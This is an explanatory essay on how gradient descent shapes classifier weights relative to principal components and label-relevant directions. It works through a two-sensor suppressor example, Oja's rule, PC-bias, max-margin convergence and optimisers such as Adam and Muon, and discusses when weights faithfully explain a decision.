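# How gradient descent aligns classifier weights with dominant input patterns, and when the result explains a decision

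## What does a weight vector do, and when would it count as an explanation?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns a class, such as "cat" or "dog". In a neural network, this function has many adjustable values called weights. Gradient descent sets them by starting from arbitrary values and changing them in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on labelled examples. Each step adds to a neuron's weights a multiple of the inputs it received. Trained weights therefore carry traces of the data, and people who display them as images sometimes recognise what they see.

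That resemblance does not necessarily mean that training has found the main patterns in the inputs. Principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, finds such patterns without using labels. Recognising what the weights look like also may not explain why the network decides as it does. Both problems arise even in a classifier with one neuron and two inputs.

### Neurons, layers and gradient descent

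A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is its weight vector $w$, and the sum is the dot product of $w$ with the input vector $x$. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, start from the geometric form of this sum:

$$w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\|w\|$ and $\|x\|$ are the lengths (norms) of the two vectors and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The cosine measures their alignment. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the weights (1, −1) and the input (3, 2), the output is 3 − 2 = 1 and the cosine is only about 0.2. Multiplying the input by ten raises the output to 10 but leaves the cosine unchanged. A large output therefore doesn't prove that the weights and input are well aligned, because the input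 may just be large.

A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. If their weight vectors are the rows of a matrix $W$, the layer computes $\phi(Wx)$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, several layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, the sign of a single score is enough to determine the class. Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, to their sum before applying $\phi$.

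Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a single neuron that should output a label $s$, a simple loss is $\tfrac12(w\cdot x - s)^2$. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(w\cdot x - s)\,x$$

The bracket is a single number, the error, so the update is always a multiple of $x$. Other losses change that number but not the form of the update. The same holds for a neuron deep inside a network, where the bracket becomes the slope of the loss with respect to that neuron's sum. Under plain gradient descent, the total change in a weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs it received during training. Because the coefficients can be positive or negative, that change may be a difference of two inputs that looks like neither.

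### A dataset with two inputs

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a situation that brain researchers meet often. One sensor picks up the signal of interest together with a strong disturbance, say the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up the disturbance alone. Write $s$ for the signal, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance and serves as the class label, and $d$ for the disturbance, which is independent of $s$ and has mean 0. The inputs are

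$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Haufe and colleagues don't specify how strong the disturbance is. To get definite numbers, we can give it a variance of 4, which makes it typically twice as large as the signal.

The disturbance is a distractor, meaning variation in the inputs that is unrelated to the target. The second input is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical link to the label, but a model can use it to cancel the distractor in the first input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the medical example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and also relies on a noise probe in an unaffected region.

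Since $x_1 - x_2 = s$, the weights (1, −1) recover the label exactly. They are therefore the best linear weights, and training on the squared loss with small enough steps converges to them. The signal pattern, the direction in which the inputs change when the class changes, is a different vector. If $d$ stays fixed and $s$ switches from −1 to +1, the point moves two units along the first axis and none along the second, so the pattern is (1, 0).

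The two vectors differ because the weights must cancel the distractor as well as recover the signal. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, analyse the same data and write the distractor as a movement along (1, 1), because $d$ enters both inputs equally. Good weights must give 1 when multiplied with the signal pattern and 0 when multiplied with the distractor direction. The first condition gives $w_1 = 1$, and the second, $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, then gives $w_2 = -1$. If the distractor reached the second sensor at double strength, its direction would be (1, 2) and the best weights would become (1, −½), even though the signal had not changed. Kindermans and colleagues write that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector.

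Two examples show how such weights can arise from inputs that do not resemble them. With $s = +1$ and $d = 2$ the input is (3, 2), and with $s = -1$ and $d = 3$ it is (2, 3). Both lie close to the diagonal. Starting from zero weights, the update rule adds a multiple of the first input and subtracts the same multiple of the second, so the weights become a multiple of (3, 2) − (2, 3) = (1, −1). The pair is hand-picked, and averaging over the whole dataset produces such weights less directly, but the same arithmetic applies in general.

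The weight on a suppressor can be positive and large. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ only in the first input, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, while the second input has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives the second input twice the weight of the first, and the weighted sum of the two inputs has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

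### Which directions dominate the inputs

The variance of an input is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two inputs is the average product of their deviations from their means, which is positive when they tend to rise together. For the two-input dataset the variance of $x_1$ is 1 + 4 = 5, the variance of $x_2$ is 4, and their covariance is 4, since $d$ is all they share. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

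$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector $v$ of a matrix $\Sigma$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and ranks them by eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector (Honeine, 2014, *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*), so the top eigenvector is the direction of largest variance. Here the eigenvalues are about 8.53 and 0.47. The first principal component is about (0.75, 0.66), near the diagonal along which the disturbance moves both inputs, and it accounts for 95% of the total variance.

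This calculation doesn't use the label. The first component and the best weights are more than 86 degrees apart (cosine about 0.06). The best weights lie almost exactly along the second component, (0.66, −0.75), which has the least variance. An analyst compressing the data to one dimension would discard that component.

This also happens outside toy data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model trained in two stages on different material. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could identify which stage a piece of material belonged to. The two groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components of the same activations, so the information that separated them lay in directions of low variance.

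Whitening removes such differences in variance by rotating the data onto the principal components and dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. Every direction then has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated, so PCA can no longer rank directions by variance. In the two-input dataset, the signal pattern and the best weights are both about (0.26, 0.97) after whitening. They differ in the original coordinates only because the inputs there are correlated and have unequal variances.

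The analysis so far uses deviations from the mean, which is zero for this dataset. Many real inputs, such as pixel brightness, are never negative, so their mean is far from zero. Gradient descent multiplies the error by the raw input $x$, not by $x$ minus its mean, so the leading direction that matters is that of the uncentred counterpart of the covariance matrix, the average of $xx^\top$. As Honeine writes, the covariance matrix equals this uncentred matrix minus $\mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector. A large mean therefore adds a large eigenvalue to the uncentred matrix in the direction of $\mu$.

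Suppose the second sensor has a constant offset of 10. The covariance matrix stays the same, and so do the best weights, given a bias of 10 to cancel the offset. But in the uncentred matrix, the lower right entry becomes 104 and the leading eigenvector moves from (0.75, 0.66) to about (0.04, 1.00), almost exactly the direction of the mean. A dominant direction can therefore be one of large variance or, for uncentred data, one of large average squared size, which a constant offset alone can produce.

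Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, treat the claim that the leading uncentred direction is the mean as a folk theorem that holds only under restrictions, chiefly that the mean is large relative to the spread of the data. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a study of trading signals, states the exact condition. The mean direction must be uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it, and must carry more squared size than any direction at right angles to it. The offset example has a covariance of 4, so it slightly fails the first requirement and the match is close but not perfect. On real data, *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) found the two directions "almost" collinear.

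In language models, centring can change what an analyst sees. The output weights form a matrix with one row per vocabulary item. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied two Pythia models and one OLMo-2 model, from families with openly released training checkpoints, and found that the average row ended up with a cosine close to 1 to the matrix's leading direction. That direction was an offset shared by the whole vocabulary, although it looked like the vocabulary's main structure. Centring does not always remove a dominant direction, though. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction held 93% of the variance of the centred activations in Pythia-160M's middle layers, against about 4% in untrained copies. After the model's final normalisation step, the figure fell to 6%.

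### What is common, what varies with the class, what the output depends on

The two-input dataset now has three directions that someone might present as "what the classifier has learnt". The last column below gives the share of labels that the sign of the data's projection onto each direction would predict correctly if $d$ is normally distributed.

| Direction | Vector | Variance along it | Labels right |
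|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.75, 0.66) | 8.53 | 60% |
| Signal pattern | (1, 0) | 5 | 69% |
| Best linear weights | (1, −1), scaled to length 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

Here, the vectors with higher variance have lower accuracy because the shared disturbance is strong. With a weak disturbance, the order could differ. But the three vectors are answers to different questions, whatever the numbers are.

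The principal component describes what is common in the data, which is mostly heartbeat. The signal pattern describes what varies with the class, which is usually what a scientist wants. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who must decide where to cut without damaging a brain function. If the surgeon took large classifier weights as a map of that function, they could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one. But the aim of a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate is accurate decoding, so it doesn't matter whether the weights resemble anything in the brain.

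Only the weight vector describes the model. It gives the direction in which a linear classifier's output rises fastest, as *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) notes. Suppose a cruder classifier than the best one has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the second sensor. Both classifiers receive the same data, so the principal component and the signal pattern are the same for both and can't show which classifier is in use. Yet a fault in the second sensor would ruin the best classifier's predictions without affecting the cruder one's.

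There is disagreement about how to describe the suppressor's role. Gjølbye and colleagues call it a false positive when an explanation assigns importance to a suppressor, since that input has no statistical link to the target. In the best classifier, even the output is uncorrelated with $x_2$ across the dataset, because the subtraction removes $x_2$'s contribution entirely. But raising $x_2$ by one with $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by one. "False positive" is therefore the right verdict if the explanation is meant to show where the signal is, but an explanation of what the output depends on would be wrong to leave $x_2$ out.

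### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that evaluations of explanations had often mixed up. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Neither property guarantees the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of both whether the interpretation is faithful and whether the model was right.

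An explanation can fit the task but misdescribe the model. For the best classifier, "It chose +1 because $x_1$ was high" is plausible, since $x_1$ is the only input that contains the signal. For the input (2, 3), $x_1$ is well above zero, so by this account the output should be +1, but the classifier outputs 2 − 3 = −1. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that a faithful explanation describes the model's decision process, which is not the same as giving a correct argument for the answer. Gjølbye and colleagues apply the same distinction when they fit their explanations to a local approximation of the model's output rather than to the true label, because using the label "would explain the task, not the model".

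Asking people which explanation looks better therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether explanations help users do their job. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and perform better, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

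Checking that the contributions sum to the output is not a sufficient test either, because different attributions can pass it. For the input (2, 3), multiplying each input by its weight gives contributions of 2 and −3, which sum to the output of −1. The attribution that Kindermans and colleagues regard as optimal for a linear model multiplies the weights by the signal alone and gives −1 and 0, which also sum to −1. The first pair reproduces the classifier's arithmetic. The second attributes the output to the part of the input that contained the label, but computing it requires knowledge of the data as well as the weights.

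The weights and bias of a linear classifier describe it with complete faithfulness because they are the model, but a person may not be able to use them. With two inputs, the weights (1, −1) are easy to read as "subtract the second sensor from the first". Brain recordings have thousands of inputs, and *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) lists high correlation between inputs, weak signals and the number of inputs as familiar obstacles to reading weight maps there. Each weight is correct, but its size depends on what all the other inputs contribute to cancelling the noise.

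A deep ReLU network also has an exact formula for each input. A ReLU either passes a neuron's sum on unchanged or sets it to zero. For a given input, we can delete the neurons at zero and multiply the remaining matrices together to get a single matrix (plus a constant, if there are biases) that gives the network's output exactly. A different input may switch on different neurons and so produce a different matrix. Böhle and colleagues accept that such a matrix is an accurate summary but point out that people generally cannot make sense of it.

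Jacovi and Goldberg prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no judgment, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something and will be wrong on some inputs. The ReLU matrix has the opposite problem, since it loses nothing for the input in question but gives the reader nothing usable. Weights that resemble the input would be easier to read, but the resemblance would not make the formula more exact, and it could come from the heartbeat as easily as from the signal.

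## Does gradient descent on labelled data find the principal components?

Gradient descent on labelled data usually does not find the principal components. The final weights of a linear classifier depend on how the inputs relate to the labels, and in the two-input dataset they lie almost at right angles to the first principal component. But the variances of the inputs affect how quickly the weights settle along each direction, so dominant directions matter most early in training. Some simple learning rules converge to principal components, and a classifier's update rule differs from these rules in only a few symbols.

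### Learning rules that find them without labels

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. For a model neuron with output $y = w\cdot x$, Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, writes the simplest version of this idea as the weight update $\eta\,y\,x$, which uses no label. Averaged over the data, the update is $\eta\,Cw$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$. For the two-input dataset, $C$ equals the covariance matrix because the means are zero.

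Each average update multiplies the coordinate of $w$ along an eigenvector of $C$ by $1 + \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. All the coordinates grow, but the one with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest, so $w$ turns towards the leading eigenvector while its length goes to infinity.

Erkki Oja published a rule in 1982 that keeps the turning and stops the growth. Suppose we rescale $w$ to length 1 after every Hebbian step. Since $w\cdot x = y$, the length after a small step is about $1 + \eta y^2$, and dividing by it gives

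$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y\,x - y^2 w).$$

The average update is now $\eta\,(Cw - (w^\top C w)\,w)$. It is zero when $Cw = (w^\top C w)\,w$, meaning $w$ is an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda = w^\top C w$. For an eigenvector, $w^\top C w$ also equals $\lambda\|w\|^2$, so $w$ must have length 1.

Every eigenvector of length 1 passes this test, but only the leading one is stable. If $w$ equals the eigenvector $v_j$ plus a small component $\varepsilon$ along another eigenvector $v_k$, the next update changes that component by $\eta\varepsilon(\lambda_k - \lambda_j)$. The component grows whenever $v_k$ has the larger eigenvalue, and $w$ moves away from $v_j$. All such components shrink only when $v_j$ has the largest eigenvalue.

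On the two-input dataset, Oja's rule converges to (0.75, 0.66) or its negative. About 93% of the variance of the neuron's output then comes from the heartbeat. If the second sensor has its offset of 10 and the mean is not subtracted, the rule converges near (0.04, 1.00), because it then uses the uncentred matrix. Several neurons that follow the rule independently would all learn the same direction. Tyulmankov describes extensions in which connections between the output neurons let them learn the first several components.

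A linear autoencoder gets nearly the same result from ordinary gradient descent. It is a two-layer network with no nonlinear function, trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a small number $k$ of hidden neurons. If $A$ is the first layer and $B$ the second, the loss is $\tfrac12\|x - BAx\|^2$. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that the best $BA$ projects the data onto the first $k$ principal components. They also proved that every other point with zero gradient is a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction, so training cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum.

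Their result determines the subspace that the network keeps, but not the individual components. We can replace $A$ by $QA$ and $B$ by $BQ^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, without changing the product. With ten hidden neurons, each neuron's weights may therefore be any mixture of the first ten components. The direction is fixed, apart from its sign and length, only when there is a single hidden neuron. In the two-input dataset, that direction is (0.75, 0.66), and the reconstruction loses 0.47 out of a total variance of 9.

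### The classifier's update

Oja's rule can also be written as an error multiplied by an output. The classifier's rule multiplies an error by an input:

$$\text{Oja: } \Delta w = \eta\,(x - y\,w)\,y \qquad\qquad \text{classifier: } \Delta w = \eta\,(s - y)\,x$$

The error in Oja's rule is the part of the input that the neuron cannot reconstruct from its own output, whereas the error in the classifier's rule is the difference between the output and the label. Tyulmankov calls Oja's rule, in a sense, a reversed version of the perceptron rule, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. The perceptron rule has the same form as the classifier's rule.

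Other losses change only the number that multiplies $x$. For the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-sy})$, that number is $s/(1+e^{sy})$ instead of $s - y$, so examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin hardly change the weights. The perceptron compares the label with the sign of the output, so correctly classified examples don't change the weights at all.

The update to each hidden neuron's weights is also a multiple of the input. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) write the first-layer update as $\lambda\,W_2^\top(\text{target} - \text{output})\,x^\top$, where $\lambda$ is the step size, $W_2$ is the second layer's weight matrix and $x$ is the input. Each row of this update is the change to one hidden neuron's weights.

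If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of the inputs. Gradient descent never updates the weights along a direction at right angles to every training input. For instance, if a pixel is black in every training image, its weight keeps its starting value unless weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, removes it. If the weights started at random, that value is noise, but it could still affect a decision if the pixel lit up in a later image.

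Staying in the span is a weak restriction, however. Any two inputs that don't lie on one line through the origin span the whole plane, so the best weights (1, −1) and the first principal component are both available to the two-input classifier. To see which one training approaches, we need the average update, which for the squared loss is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(b - Cw), \qquad b = \text{average of } s\,x.$$

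The labels appear only in $b$, which for centred data is the covariance of the inputs with the label. With two equally common classes, $b$ is half the difference between the class means. In the two-input dataset it is (1, 0), the signal pattern. The other term, $-Cw$, is Hebb's update with its sign reversed. It weakens the neuron's existing responses, most strongly along directions of large variance.

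### Fast along large variance, but not necessarily far

Along a principal direction with variance $\lambda_k$, the update involves only one coordinate of $w$. If $b_k$ is the coordinate of $b$ in that direction, the weight after $t$ steps from zero is

$$c_k(t) = \frac{b_k}{\lambda_k}\left(1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_k)^t\right).$$

At each step, the gap between the weight along component $k$ and its final value is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda_k$, so training finishes sooner along directions of large variance. But the final weight is $b_k/\lambda_k$, the covariance with the label divided by the variance, so for a given covariance, directions with larger variance need smaller weights.

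The table below shows how the weights change during gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and averages over the whole two-input dataset. The last column again assumes that the disturbance is normally distributed.

| Steps | Weights | Cosine with first principal component | Cosine with best weights | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 5 | (0.27, −0.17) | 0.28 | 0.98 | 91% |
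| 10 | (0.42, −0.35) | 0.16 | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| 50 | (0.92, −0.90) | 0.07 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Limit | (1, −1) | 0.06 | 1 | 100% |

The first gradient step follows the signal pattern and has a cosine of 0.75 with the first principal component. This alignment falls from then on, whereas under Oja's rule it rises.

The path is easier to understand in principal coordinates. The weight along the first component, which has the larger variance, converges many times faster than the weight along the second but ends sixteen times smaller, at 0.09 compared with 1.41. After one step, the first weight has covered 85% of the distance to its final value and the second 5%. After ten steps, the first has almost converged, while the second has covered 38% and takes 48 steps in total to reach 90%.

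A large weight on small inputs could have little effect on the output, so weights alone don't show which component matters more. Here the second component accounts for about 93% of the variance in the trained classifier's output.

The dominant direction also limits how fast gradient descent can learn the weights along the other directions. If $\eta\lambda_k$ exceeds 2, the weight along that direction overshoots by more at every step and diverges. The largest variance, 8.53, therefore restricts the step size to less than 0.23, even though a step eighteen times larger would be stable for the second component alone.

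A constant offset makes this worse. Suppose the second sensor again has its offset of 10 and the neuron learns a bias, which acts as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The leading eigenvalue of $C$ is then about 105 and the smallest about 0.008. At a step size of 0.019, just below the limit, the slowest direction needs more than 15,000 steps to get 90% of the way. The offset carries no information about the label, and the final classifier cancels it, but it largely determines how long training takes. Subtracting the mean before training avoids the problem.

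### The principal-components bias in deeper networks

A one-layer linear model is a special case, since its loss has a single valley. A deep linear network, in which several weight matrices follow each other without nonlinear functions, computes nothing that a single matrix couldn't, but its loss has a more complicated shape. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that the same ordering survives there if the hidden layers are wide. Let $w_j$ be the column of the overall matrix that acts on the $j$-th principal direction. Early in training,

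$$w_j(t) \approx r_j^{\,t}\,w_j(0) + (1 - r_j^{\,t})\,w_j^{\text{opt}}, \qquad r_j = 1 - \mu L d_j,$$

where $\mu$ is the step size, $L$ the number of layers, and $d_j$ the sum of the squared inputs along that direction. The random starting weights fade and the best weights take their place, and both happen fastest where $d_j$ is largest. With one layer and a zero start, this is the formula that applied to the two-input dataset. They call the effect the principal-components bias, or PC-bias. Because $d_j$ comes from the inputs alone, this rate doesn't depend on the labels.

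The proof relies on the network being wide. When every layer takes a gradient step, the overall matrix changes by a sum of $L$ terms, one per layer. Each term is the gradient of the one-layer model, multiplied on both sides by matrices built from the layers above and below. In a wide network with suitably scaled random weights, those matrices are close to the identity, so the $L$ layers together behave like one layer with a step size $L$ times larger.

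The approximation gets worse as training goes on. In simulations of five-layer linear networks 1,024 neurons wide, the matrices from the layers above began to drift around when test accuracy peaked, while those from the layers below stayed close to the identity throughout. Another theorem covers this later stage, in which each column's convergence still depends on its own $d_j$, but in a more complicated way.

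To test the prediction, Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten five-layer linear networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. They rotated each network's overall weights into principal coordinates, then tracked the weights' distance from the best linear classifier and the spread between the ten networks. The distance and the spread both shrank faster along the larger components. The best weights were often larger along the smaller components, as they are in the two-input dataset, so a weight there might seem slow only because it has further to go, but the ordering remained when they normalised for this.

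Whitening is a more direct test because it changes the variances but leaves the classes as linearly separable as before. On whitened images, the linear networks showed no preference for any principal direction. Linear networks trained on the original images fitted the true labels faster than randomly shuffled ones, which Hacohen and Weinshall attribute to the true classes being correlated with the leading components. On whitened images, the two training curves were the same. The evidence that the variances cause the ordering in linear networks is therefore strong.

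The evidence is weaker for nonlinear networks, partly because such a network has no single overall matrix to rotate into the principal-component basis. Hacohen and Weinshall constructed an approximate matrix for a convolutional network by ignoring its nonlinear operations. The matrix's weights on the leading components settled early, while many of those on the smallest components hardly changed. It is unclear how much of the network's behaviour this approximation captures.

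They also tested the intact networks on images reduced to their first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then declined. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising for longer. This suggests that the networks relied first on the leading components and later on finer detail that the reduced images lacked.

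Separately trained networks tend to learn the same images early, and Hacohen and Weinshall asked whether PC-bias was the reason. For each image, they found how many leading components a linear classifier needed to label it correctly. The fewer components an image needed, the earlier nonlinear networks tended to learn it (correlation −0.93). That could mean only that easy images are easy for every method, so the whitening experiment is more informative. In linear networks, whitening the images made the networks' agreement about the order collapse. In the nonlinear VGG-19 network, it reduced the agreement much less, although the agreement fell by about half among the 20% of images learnt fastest. The variances of the components therefore explain part of the order at the start of training, and something else explains most of the rest.

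Because of this bias, weights that fit the smallest components are among the last to develop. This is a reason to stop training early when those components are mostly noise, as researchers often assume for natural photographs. To check this, Hacohen and Weinshall amplified either the top or bottom 1.5% of principal components tenfold and trained on the altered images. Stopping early helped more when they had amplified the bottom components, in both linear and nonlinear networks.

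Early stopping gives the dominant directions more influence, so whether it is good advice depends on how useful those directions are for predicting the labels. In the two-input dataset, the smaller component carries most of the signal, and a classifier stopped after one step would get 69% of labels right instead of 100%.

### When the link to the labels sets the order

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) had earlier derived an ordering that does depend on the targets, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on whitened inputs. Whitening makes all the input variances equal, so the only remaining information in the data that affects training is the input-output correlation matrix. This matrix is the average of target times input, which extends $b$ to several outputs. A singular value decomposition splits it into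 modes, each linking one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs with a strength $m$.

Under suitable starting weights, the modes develop independently. If $a$ is the strength with which the network already reproduces a mode, then

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(m - a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The factor $m - a$ is the remaining error. The factor $a$ is there because the signal passes through two layers, and the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weight in the other. When both weights are tiny, both gradients are tiny too, so a mode stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. From a small starting value $\varepsilon$, learning a mode takes a time of about $(\tau/m)\ln(m/\varepsilon)$. A mode twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long.

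For example, if two modes have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final value when the stronger one has reached half of its own. In a one-layer network that starts at zero, all modes would reach the same fraction of their final values at the same time, because the equation has no factor $a$. Depth and small starting weights together make the network learn stronger modes before weaker ones.

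Saxe and colleagues used this sequence in the 2018 paper to model how children learn categories. In their smallest example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the properties than the distinctions between bird and fish or between tree and flower, so the network learns it earlier. In the 2013 paper, they also compared the equations with a nonlinear network on a similar task. They found that the curves were close but warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

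Hacohen and Weinshall attribute the difference between this account and theirs to its assumption of whitened inputs. Whitening does make every $d_j$ equal, so the bias they describe cannot appear, and only the link to the targets can rank the directions. But the two theories also assume different starting weights, which makes them disagree even on whitened data. Hacohen and Weinshall's formula then gives all directions the same rate, while the equation above gives stronger modes a higher one. Saxe and colleagues assume weights near zero, which create a slow start. Hacohen and Weinshall assume wide layers whose starting weights are large enough to pass signals through at full strength, which removes the slow start.

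On ordinary, unwhitened data the two orderings often agree. The average update is zero at the best weights $w^*$, so $b = Cw^*$, and each principal component's covariance with the label equals its variance times its best weight. In the two-input dataset this gives 8.53 × 0.088 ≈ 0.75 for the first component and 0.47 × 1.41 ≈ 0.66 for the second, so the first has the larger covariance even though its best weight is much smaller. Ordering by covariance with the label can therefore also favour dominant directions if they contain some signal, but pure distractors have no covariance with the label, however large their variance.

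The last case also explains why the autoencoder finds principal components. Its targets are its inputs, so the input-output matrix is $C$ itself, and the modes are the principal components. When the targets are class labels, the modes generally differ from the principal components.

### Logistic loss and the widest margin

Training with the squared loss converges to weights that minimize it. Most classifiers use the logistic loss or its multiclass version, which may have no minimum. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, doubling its length lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training and only their direction can converge.

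Daniel Soudry and colleagues found in 2017 that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction of maximum margin, as Ji and Telgarsky (2018) state the result in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*. The margin of a unit vector $u$ is the smallest value of $s_i\,u\cdot x_i$ over the training examples, so the maximum-margin direction keeps the closest examples as far from the boundary as possible.

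This happens because the slope of the loss multiplies the update from a correctly classified example by about $e^{-m}$, where $m = s\,w\cdot x$. If two examples have $m = 10$ and $m = 12$, the first has about 7 times the influence. Once the weights have doubled in length, the values are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, affect the direction of the weights.

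Variance has no direct role in this limit. For the two examples from the previous section, (3, 2) with label +1 and (2, 3) with label −1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, −1). Moving the examples out to (30, 29) and (29, 30) multiplies their average squared size along the diagonal by about 140 but leaves the maximum-margin direction and the margin unchanged. In the full two-input dataset, every example has the same margin under (1, −1), and logistic training converges to the same direction as squared-loss training.

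Ji and Telgarsky extended the analysis to deep linear networks. They found that each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a matrix of rank one, which responds to a single input direction $v$ and produces a single output direction $u$. Each layer's $u$ also aligns with the next layer's $v$. With logistic loss, the first layer's $v$ converges to the maximum-margin direction, so all its neurons end up with multiples of the same weight vector.

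The proof uses the fact that the difference $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} - W_k W_k^\top$ between neighbouring layers stays constant under gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. As the weights grow without limit, this difference becomes negligible relative to the two products, so their leading directions coincide. The last layer has a single row and therefore rank one, so the layers below it must approach rank one as well.

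Ji and Telgarsky assume linearly separable data and a starting loss no higher than that of a classifier with zero weights. Their maximum-margin result also requires the support vectors to span the input space. In a preliminary experiment, they found a form of the alignment in AlexNet, a nonlinear image network. The theorem implies that neurons whose weights look similar when displayed as pictures may be copies of one boundary direction, which isn't necessarily a principal component.

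### Adam and Muon

Few large models use plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If Adam uses only the current gradient, each update depends only on the gradient's sign. For a single example (3, 1) with label +1, gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (3, 1), while this version of Adam moves them along (1, 1), so the larger input no longer gets the larger weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, on separable data, Adam also converges to a different maximum-margin solution from gradient descent, one that limits the largest single weight instead of the length of the weight vector.

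Adam's rescaling weakens the preference for large inputs, but it acts on each input separately, and a principal component is usually a mixture of inputs. In the two-input dataset, the sensors have similar variances of 5 and 4, and the large difference in variance appears only along the diagonals. Sign descent with a step of 0.1 reaches (0.6, −0.5) after six steps, compared with (0.30, −0.21) for gradient descent, partly because sign descent's steps don't shrink with the gradient. It then alternates between (0.7, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.7) until the step size is reduced.

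Vasudeva and colleagues studied a nonlinear two-layer ReLU network. In their data, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. Under gradient descent, all the neurons aligned with the horizontal axis, giving a straight boundary that ignored the vertical coordinate. Under Adam, they aligned with three directions, and the boundary bent around the clusters. Networks trained with Adam were also more accurate on several benchmarks in which a simple but unreliable feature predicts most of the labels.

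These results concern simple and complex features, which are not the same as directions of large and small variance. In the plotted clusters, however, the simple feature is the horizontal input, which also has the larger variance (0.10, against 0.055 for the vertical input). It is also the only input that covaries with the label. Gradient descent could therefore prefer the horizontal input because it is simpler, because it varies more, or because it covaries with the label.

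Muon, a newer optimiser, decomposes the gradient of each weight matrix into modes and sets all their strengths to about 1 before taking the step. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) mentions DeepSeek-V4 and the small chatbot NanoChat among the models trained with it, and compares a simplified Muon with gradient descent in deep linear networks. Gradient descent learns the modes one at a time, strongest first. Simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the weakest finish first because their final strengths are the smallest.

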